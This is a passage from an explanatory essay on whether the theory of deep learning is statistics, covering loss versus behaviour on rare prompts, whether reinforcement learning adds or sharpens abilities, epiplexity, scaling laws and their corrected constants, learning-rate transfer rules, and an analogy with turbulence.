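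The experiment suits invariant training perfectly, but Bottou admits that real problems did not. On those, the method sometimes brought a small improvement, but only after finicky tuning, and he concludes that its loss is too hard to minimise reliably. He had more success collecting a wide range of features before choosing among them. Ordinary training tends to drop a feature that adds nothing on the training distribution, even if it would be useful on another. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which differences between imaging machines cause problems, even ordinary training worked well when it started from richer features. Bottou suspects that the features may matter more than the search for invariance.

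### Equal loss, different answers

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that even a perfect score on new text from the training distribution does not determine important parts of a language model's behaviour. The average loss weights each prompt by its probability, so rare prompts barely affect it.

Suppose a certain question appears in one text in a million. Model A gives the correct answer a probability of 99%, and model B gives it 1%, with a single wrong answer taking the rest. The two are otherwise identical. If model A's probabilities are the true ones, model B's extra loss per text is

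0.000001 × [0.99 log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.99)] ≈ 0.0000045 nats

A text of 1,000 tokens might have a total loss of 2,000 nats, so the models' losses differ by about two parts in a billion. But anyone who asks that question will immediately notice that the models behave differently. People often ask language models unusual questions, and a prompt that lists worked examples is also an unusual document.

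If a prompt has probability zero, the loss doesn't depend on the model's response to it at all. Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings such as aabb and aaabbb. These obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. They then gave it prompts such as abaa, which already break the second rule, and checked whether it still made the numbers equal, for instance by adding bb. They also trained two other versions with extra examples, which taught one to break the first rule on such prompts and the other to keep it:

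| Training | Loss on new strings | Keeps the numbers equal on impossible prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra examples that keep the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The extra examples show that models with nearly equal losses can behave in opposite ways. Nothing in the ordinary models' data rewarded keeping the rule on such prompts, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias. That figure is an average over 20 training runs with the same data and method but different random seeds. The runs ranged from 34% to 63%, so the data and training method together did not determine what the model would do.

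Their next case is in-context learning. Xie and colleagues had proved that a model which matches its training distribution exactly will learn from enough examples in a prompt. Reizinger and colleagues proved that a model can match the distribution as closely as one likes and still get the answer wrong. They start with a model that learns correctly and change it only on prompts with n examples, giving the runner-up answer slightly more probability than the right one. The extra loss is at most about

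0.69 × cⁿ

where c is less than 1 and limits how probable it is that ordinary text continues in the form of such a prompt. If c is 0.5, then 20 examples bring the limit below one millionth of a nat. More examples make the task clearer, but they also make the prompt rarer, so a wrong answer costs less. Reizinger and colleagues built this model by hand, and ordinary training may never produce one like it. The proof does show that a low loss alone can't explain why real models learn from prompts.

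In Reizinger and colleagues' third case, two networks compute the same function with different parameters, but can behave differently after developers train them further on something new. The researchers cite an experiment in which transformers with the same initial loss differed by 10% in accuracy after further training on another task.

### Reward in place of likelihood

Developers now deliberately move language models away from the distribution of their training text. In *reinforcement learning*, training raises the average score, or *reward*, of the answers that the model writes. For mathematics and programming, a computer can often do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the program on test cases. The quantity to maximise is

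average reward = Σ p(answer) × reward(answer)

where p is the model's own probability of writing each answer. Maximum likelihood would match the 60% frequency with which "sat" followed "the cat" in the earlier example. If "sat" earns a reward of 1 and every other word earns 0, the best policy is to write "sat" every time.

The model also produces its own training data. In a common method called GRPO, it writes several answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If one of eight answers is right, the average is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above it and each wrong one is 0.125 below. Training then makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. Each update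 changes p and therefore which answers the model tries next, so the data no longer come from a fixed source.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of training as the key driver behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Kalai had tried to settle in an online collaboration in 2010 (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

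The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about walking along the edges of a many-sided solid from one corner to another. On a cube, which has six faces in three dimensions, no two corners are more than three edges apart. The conjecture stated that a polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions limits this distance for every solid, and the disproof shows that no polynomial does. Huiberts notes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The system can't have copied the disproof from its training data, because nobody had found one. But we can't tell from one proof how much reinforcement learning contributes to such abilities.

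### Does reward add abilities or sharpen them?

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A made-up pair of problems shows why it matters:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 5% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
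| Average with one attempt (pass@1) | 3% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts (pass@256) | 96% | 50% |

The base model solves more problems than the trained model when both get many attempts, even though the trained model does far better on a single attempt. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained counterpart when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that current training methods mostly raise the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend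 what a model could solve.

Some later evidence supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, much longer training improved reasoning modestly and formatting more.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame the usual practice of training a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning. In their tests on a model with one billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 after this step, and raised both without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped the step in their mathematics experiments and still found that the base models overtook those trained with reinforcement learning. Yue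 and colleagues also allowed many more attempts, and a base model that is behind after 32 attempts may be ahead after several hundred.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by coloured tape, so no model could have seen solutions in it. A model with four billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. Rewarding only perfect programs taught it nothing, since it never wrote one. Sun and colleagues instead began by giving partial credit for each test case passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were perfect. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. In separate experiments on simulating bouncing balls, models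 handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar tasks, but struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

Other results also suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent learned to answer questions it had previously failed and had not seen in training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that frequent, accurate rewards can teach behaviour that was almost absent before. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), an image generator failed 32 times in a row on each of 31 prompts about where to place two objects, and succeeded 93% of the time after training. Thirty-two failures are weak evidence that a skill is missing, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time would fail 32 times in a row about half the time. But even the best of 128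 pictures from the original model did not match the trained model's results. On other skills, training mostly amplified what the model could already do.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, explains much of the disagreement by looking at where each model starts. Qu taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 12345 into 23451, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, turning 12345 into 42345. The models then had to carry out sequences of both, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. Some had first seen a few worked combinations:

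| Worked combinations seen | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after rewards | Gemma-3-1B, before and after rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 48% |
| 100 | 6%, 45% | 55%, 98% |
| 300 | 75%, 99% | 96%, 99% |

All these models could do each operation separately almost without error, so that ability alone was not enough. Gemma's improvement from zero is only an apparent exception, because it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the rewards could reinforce those rare successes.

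On this account, Yue and colleagues are right about training that rewards only complete solutions, and Sun and colleagues found a way to make the first successes reachable. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "new". A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so no correct answer is impossible before this training. But an ability that would take a billion attempts to appear is new for practical purposes. The training text alone doesn't determine which abilities a model will have, because they also depend on the rewards and on which answers the model happens to try.

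### What a learner with limited time can extract

Reinforcement learning also raises a puzzle about where a model's knowledge comes from. AlphaZero learned to play games at a superhuman level using only the rules and games against itself. The rules and its training program are short. By the usual measures of information, a fixed calculation can't add much to its input, so AlphaZero's large network should contain little more than the rules.

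Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that those measures ignore computing time. An observer with unlimited time could work out perfect play from the rules and would learn nothing from watching it. Any real observer would learn a great deal. They therefore consider only programs P that run within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(data))

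The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call this term the *time-bounded entropy* and the program's length the *epiplexity*. The time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to the observer, and the epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can extract.

Take a million bits recorded from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Patterns such as "gliders" appear and move across the grid, although the rules don't mention them. With made-up numbers, the choice might be:

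| Program | Length in bits | Bits to specify the data | Total | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every cell as random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | yes |
| Track gliders and other objects | 20,000 | 300,000 | 320,000 | yes |
| Find the starting grid and rerun the rules | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | no |

An observer with unlimited time would choose the last program and extract 1,000 bits of structure, while one with limited time would choose the second and extract 20,000. A limited learner can therefore extract more structure than there is in the process that generated the data. This contradicts the common view that maximising likelihood can only recover that process.

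Time limits can also hide structure, as in the output of the pseudorandom generators that can fool a GAN's discriminator. Such a generator starts from a short random string, and Shannon's entropy, the standard measure, counts only the bits of that string. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer with limited computing time, nearly every bit of the output is unpredictable and there is almost nothing to learn.

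Andrew Wilson, who argued that older theory already explains generalisation, is a co-author of this paper. The two papers are compatible, because the earlier one takes the training distribution as given, while this one is about which data are worth training on. Finzi and colleagues say that existing theory offers little guidance on that choice. They estimate epiplexity from how a network's loss falls during training, and report that higher values tend to go with better performance on new kinds of task. They also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether a particular task needs that structure.

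### Shift and causation within statistics

Bottou calls this part of his lecture "Beyond statistics". A statistician can fairly object that statistics was never limited to problems that assume a single distribution. Bottou's method builds on work by the statisticians Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen, who looked for variables that predict an outcome equally well in every environment. He also cites the statistician Donald Rubin on estimating the effects of treatments.

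Suppose a hospital gives oxygen mostly to its sickest babies:

| | Died with oxygen | Died without oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

A model that used only who received oxygen to predict deaths would predict a 33% death rate if everyone got it. But oxygen helps both severely and mildly ill babies, and the overall figures are misleading because the sickest babies received it most often. Applying each group's death rate with oxygen to all 200 babies gives 40 deaths among the severely ill and 5 among the mildly ill, or 22.5%. This predicts the result of a policy the hospital has never tried. The prediction is correct if, among equally ill babies, the choice of who got oxygen was unrelated to their chances of survival.

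Statisticians have long studied decision-making too. Abraham Wald built a general theory of statistical decisions in the 1940s. In 1952 Herbert Robbins, whose work with Monro is the basis of stochastic gradient descent, studied how to choose between two options while still learning which gives the higher reward. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Reizinger and colleagues say the basic facts about models that data can't distinguish are also well known in statistics.

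The objection shows that statistics covers more than independent draws from one source, but it gives less support to the claim that existing theory explains how today's models behave. The oxygen calculation works because a doctor can say that death rates among equally ill babies given the same treatment would stay the same under the new policy. Nobody has a comparable list of what stays the same when a language model is given an unfamiliar prompt, and Bottou says that the mathematics for such problems has yet to be developed.

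## What can today's theory of deep learning predict?

Deep-learning theory can predict more before an experiment is run than its reputation suggests, but mostly about overall quantities such as the loss, and hardly at all about what a model will be able to do. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, similar to mechanics in physics. They point out that researchers can observe training completely, since they know the rule for every update and can record every weight. Training is still difficult to understand because so many weights interact.

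They give five kinds of evidence: simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits in which networks become infinitely large, simple laws found by experiment, rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and behaviour that very different networks share.

### Training that one can solve by hand

The smallest deep network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose both weights start equal, their product is a, and the correct product is s. If training takes very small steps on squared error, a changes at the rate

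2a(s − a)

This rate is tiny while a is near zero, so learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at s. Starting from a = 0.001, the network gets halfway to its target after 0.85 units of time if s is 5, and after 3.45 if s is 1. With only one weight, the rate would be s − a, so there would be no slow start, and the network would get halfway to either target in about 0.69 units.

In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that a *deep linear network*, which has many layers but no nonlinear functions, can behave like a collection of these small networks. For suitable data and starting weights, each pattern linking inputs to outputs follows its own equation, so the network learns the strongest patterns first. Real networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. But a deep linear network can compute only linear functions. Simon and colleagues say theorists have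 solved only a few special cases of networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs.

### Infinitely wide networks

A network's *width* is the number of units in a layer. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from n units, divided by √n to keep it a moderate size at the start. To change the output by 1, each unit needs to change by about 1/√n, because n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With a million units, that is a change of 0.001 each. As the width grows, the individual changes approach zero but still combine to change the output by 1.

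Since the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation describes the whole of training:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x)·(change in weights)

Here f₀ is the untrained network and g(x) lists how steeply its output at x depends on each weight. This is linear regression with g(x) as the features. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed that training such a network on squared error amounts to kernel regression with the kernel

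K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′)

which they called the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much learning from one example changes the prediction for another. Suppose there are two weights, with slopes of (1, 2) for one picture and (2, 1) for another. The kernel is 4 between the two pictures and 5 between the second picture and itself. If the prediction for the second picture is too low by 1, a step of size 0.1 raises it by 0.5 and also raises the prediction for the first by 0.4.

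One can compute this kernel from the network's design before training, whereas a compression bound requires a trained network. Together with the structure of the data, the kernel accurately predicts test error for networks in this regime. It also reproduces double descent.

But the features never change in this theory, so it misses feature learning and often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Dividing the sum by n instead of √n lets the features change, because each unit then has to change by about 1 to have the same effect on the output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the larger network's output was multiplied by 30, the loss fell although the weights hardly moved. When it was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three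 units. Theorists call the first kind of training *lazy* and the second *rich*. The kernel describes only lazy training, though there is evidence that further training of an existing language model comes close to it.

### Laws found by experiment

Some quantities follow simple rules even in networks too complex to solve exactly. Suppose the loss near its minimum is cw²/2, where c measures the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.02 and c = 110, the multiplier is −1.2, so w overshoots the minimum by more with each step. Training is stable only if the curvature stays below 2/η, which is 100 here.

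Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the loss's largest curvature while training three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training data at every step. Whatever the learning rate η, the curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there. Later work explained that training doesn't diverge at this point because the weights' oscillations push them towards flatter regions. The initial rise in curvature is still unexplained for realistic networks.

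*Scaling laws*, which describe how the loss falls as models and data grow, matter more to industry. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the costs of a finite model and of finite training. The formula's shape comes from a classical way of splitting up statistical error, but its five constants come from the fit.

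Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would make better use of the same computing budget. They trained one, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The published constants were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the formula again. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two versions give:

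| | Original constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Cost of finite size | 406.4/N^0.3392 = 0.085 | 482.0/N^0.3478 = 0.081 |
| Cost of finite training | 410.7/D^0.2849 = 0.142 | 2,085/D^0.3658 = 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

Chinchilla itself was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with two other methods in the original paper. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, so it still favours Chinchilla, the smaller model. Ordinary statistical checks exposed the mistake in the original formula, one of deep learning's best-known laws. One warning sign was a confidence interval so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify, when there were probably fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors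 instead of adding them up.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the practical advice still holds after various changes to the analysis. Scaling laws in general are less dependable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys over 50 papers and shows that choices about training and curve fitting can alter the conclusions, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes predicting large runs from small ones as difficult. But such predictions can be very accurate. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to small models of particle collisions, then trained five larger ones. The predicted losses were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

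### Where do the exponents come from?

An extrapolation can be accurate without explaining anything. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, tried to calculate the exponent for data from the text itself. Their argument goes like this:

1. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−c.
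2. In a sample of P tokens, correlations that arise by chance have a size of about P^−1/2.
3. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance where n^−c equals P^−1/2, which is n = P^(1/2c).
4. Seeing n earlier tokens leaves some avoidable uncertainty about the next one, which shrinks as n^−u.
5. Putting the distance from step 3 into step 4, the avoidable loss shrinks as P^(−u/2c).

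They measured c and u on two collections of text:

| | c | u | Predicted exponent, u/2c | Avoidable loss removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 28% |

Transformers trained from scratch on these texts improved at about the predicted rates. Cagnetta and colleagues didn't adjust any constant in the prediction to fit those rates, so the match is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. However, they couldn't measure u for long contexts by counting and had to estimate it from the losses of trained networks, though several kinds of model gave consistent values. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use all the context within reach, which they expect to be false for kernel methods and n-gram models. They tested the theory only on contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current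 models can use more than 100,000.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the text. As a model becomes confident, the function that turns its scores into probabilities gives weaker and weaker training signals, so the avoidable loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. They also argue that the loss due to limited size falls in proportion to 1/width and 1/depth. Doubling both multiplies the number of parameters by about eight and halves this loss, so the exponent for size is also 1/3. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are within two standard errors of 1/3.

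An exponent of 1/3 means that ten times the data removes 54% of the avoidable loss, well above either figure in the table. Liu and Gore suggest that the text may determine the exponent early in training, while the network's own mathematics may determine it later. This would reconcile the two theories but needs testing. Cagnetta and colleagues' two predicted exponents differ by only 0.044, with standard errors of 0.013 and 0.025, so text with very different statistics would provide a sharper test.

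A power law in the loss isn't enough to identify its cause. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a power law for the loss from the uneven frequencies of words, and it closely matches experiments on real text. But Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks through a random network of 8,000 points. These data contain no power laws, but the loss still followed one. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives mathematical examples in which power laws in the data are neither sufficient nor necessary for a power law in the loss.

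### Carrying a learning rate to a larger network

Engineers can try dozens of learning rates on a small network, but they can usually train the largest one only once. They can't simply reuse the small network's best rate, because under the usual settings the best rate falls as networks get wider.

To see why, suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of size about 1, and a training step changes every weight by about η in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then rises by about nη. With η = 0.001, the increase is about 1 for a width of 1,000 but 10 for a width of 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the increase about the same.

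A real network has several kinds of weight that need different adjustments. Greg Yang and Edward Hu analysed rules of the form

learning rate = η₀ × width^k

together with matching rules for the starting weights. They found that if training neither stalls nor blows up as the width grows, there are only two possible outcomes. Either the features stay frozen, as with the neural tangent kernel, or they keep changing. The rule that lets them change is the *maximal update parameterisation*, or μP. In later experiments on transformers, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant across widths, so engineers could find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one.

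This is theory's clearest practical success, and it grew out of the study of infinite networks. A similar rule applies to batch size. With stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training nearly unchanged.

These rules predict good settings, but not how good the trained model will be. The theory behind μP also describes only what happens as the width approaches infinity, and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths. Other settings, such as the learning rate for LoRA, have no such theory. LoRA is a popular method of adapting a language model that leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 16.8 million entries, while a typical correction might have 65,536. *High-Dimensional Statistics* reports that LoRA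 often needs a much higher learning rate than ordinary further training, and that engineers still find that rate by trial and error.

### What nobody can derive yet

Very different networks often end up alike. Diffusion models with different designs turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, and as language models improve, their internal representations become more similar to those of image models. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple explanation exists. They also acknowledge that how similar the representations look depends heavily on the measure used.

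Theory can predict very little about which abilities a model will have. We can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.97 whether the model can multiply, and Du and colleagues had to look at the results to find the loss at which test scores begin to rise. *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists as an open problem how model size, data and task difficulty combine to make in-context learning appear.

Theorists also have not yet derived the preference for simple solutions, and it is unclear what "simple" should mean. It could refer to the length of the shortest program that computes the function, the size of a circuit for it, or the size of the weights. Theorists have characterised the preference precisely only in very specific settings.

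There is also no good account of what makes real data learnable. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no answers and has one of two labels. There are eight possible inputs, and we know the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two. If all four are equally likely, every learning method will get half of those labels right on average. This is a small case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Deep learning must therefore rely on regularities in photographs and text that arbitrary data lack. Researchers know some of these regularities, such as that large shapes are made up of smaller ones, but have no complete description. Simon and colleagues remark that there would have been no need to invent deep learning if someone could write down a formula for telling cats from dogs by their pixels.

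### The sceptics

Sceptics point out that capable people have spent decades looking for a theory of deep learning without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that successful large networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that far more researchers now work on the problem. These are reasons to keep trying, but they aren't evidence that the search will succeed.

A more serious objection is that theorists understand only networks far more primitive than large language models. Simon and colleagues concede that working up to language models will take a long time, but argue that partial theories are already useful, citing scaling laws and the rules for learning rates. The learning-rate rules support their case better, since engineers used scaling laws long before anyone could derive an exponent.

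Others doubt that a theory of weights and losses would help with what people most want to know, such as a model's goals. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics, the study of circuits inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they think all three are necessary. This is sensible, but it means that a successful mechanics of learning might still not predict which abilities a model will have. Some people say the real need is for a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues answer that both are needed.

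A final objection is that AI systems might work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, and want a theory that people can understand so that they can oversee these systems. The objection is about who will find the theory and gives no reason to doubt that one exists.

### Statistics beyond the textbook

Some of the candidates for a better theory are themselves statistical. Classical theory assumes that enough data will single out one set of parameters. Under that assumption, Bayesian model comparison adds a penalty of (d/2) log n for a model with d parameters and n examples. Neural networks break the assumption, because many different sets of weights give identical predictions. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, replaces d/2 with a number λ that can be much smaller:

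total cost ≈ n × average loss + λ log n

In this made-up example, the better of two solutions changes as data accumulate:

| | Average loss | λ | Cost with 1,000 examples | Cost with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple solution | 0.50 | 5 | 535 | 5,046 |
| Complicated solution | 0.48 | 20 | 618 | 4,984 |

Researchers who use this theory hope to explain training as a series of such switches. But the formula describes a Bayesian average over all possible weights, while gradient descent follows a single path, so applying the formula to training requires further argument.

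*High-Dimensional Statistics*, a 2026 review by twelve statisticians, states that classical principles are "no longer sufficient to explain or predict the behavior of modern AI models". It proposes studying problems in which the number of features grows along with the number of examples. This matters even in linear regression. In the earlier example with 50 features and 100 examples, the textbook large-sample formula gives an error from fitting noise of 50/100, or 0.5, times the noise variance, which is half the true figure. The double descent formulas in that example use the high-dimensional approach and give the correct figure.

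Such formulas usually assume normally distributed data, but statisticians have shown that many of them also hold for other data with the same averages and correlations. This helps explain how calculations on artificial data can predict results on real data. The approach is much less developed for transformers. The most precise results on in-context learning cover a single layer of simplified attention doing linear regression, and the review lists nearly everything more realistic as future work.

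Simon and colleagues accept the statisticians' broad answer that networks generalise because they favour simple functions. They argue that explaining how this preference arises will require studying the training process, and that the explanation will depend on particular features of networks and natural data.

### Turbulence

Deep learning could be statistics even if no statistical theory explains it yet. Turbulent water, similarly, is a fluid whose behavior is hard to predict. Physicists have had equations for the flow of water since the nineteenth century, and those equations still apply when the flow becomes turbulent, but physicists can't calculate the detailed motion of turbulent water far ahead.

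They can still predict some things about it. The *Reynolds number* of water in a pipe is

density × speed × diameter / viscosity

For water in a pipe two centimetres wide, the Reynolds number is about 1,000 at five centimetres per second, and the flow is smooth. At fifty centimetres per second it is about 10,000, and the flow is normally turbulent. Simon and colleagues compare this with the rules for learning rates, which also let an engineer know what to expect from a larger system without solving for its motion.

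The lack of a predictive theory counts against the explanation claim but not the estimation claim. A language model that learns to predict text by maximum likelihood is an estimate whether or not anyone can explain why it works so well, just as statisticians before Fisher were doing statistics without a theory of estimation. Failed predictions, such as the textbook warning about models with no training error, count against the explanation claim more heavily than the lack of a theory does.

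The comparison with turbulence is limited because what a neural network learns depends on its data as well as its equations. The equations of flow, the shape of the pipe and the initial state of the water together determine what the water does. The corresponding equations for a network are its update rules, which researchers know exactly. But a language model's data are what people have chosen to write, and no equation describes those choices.
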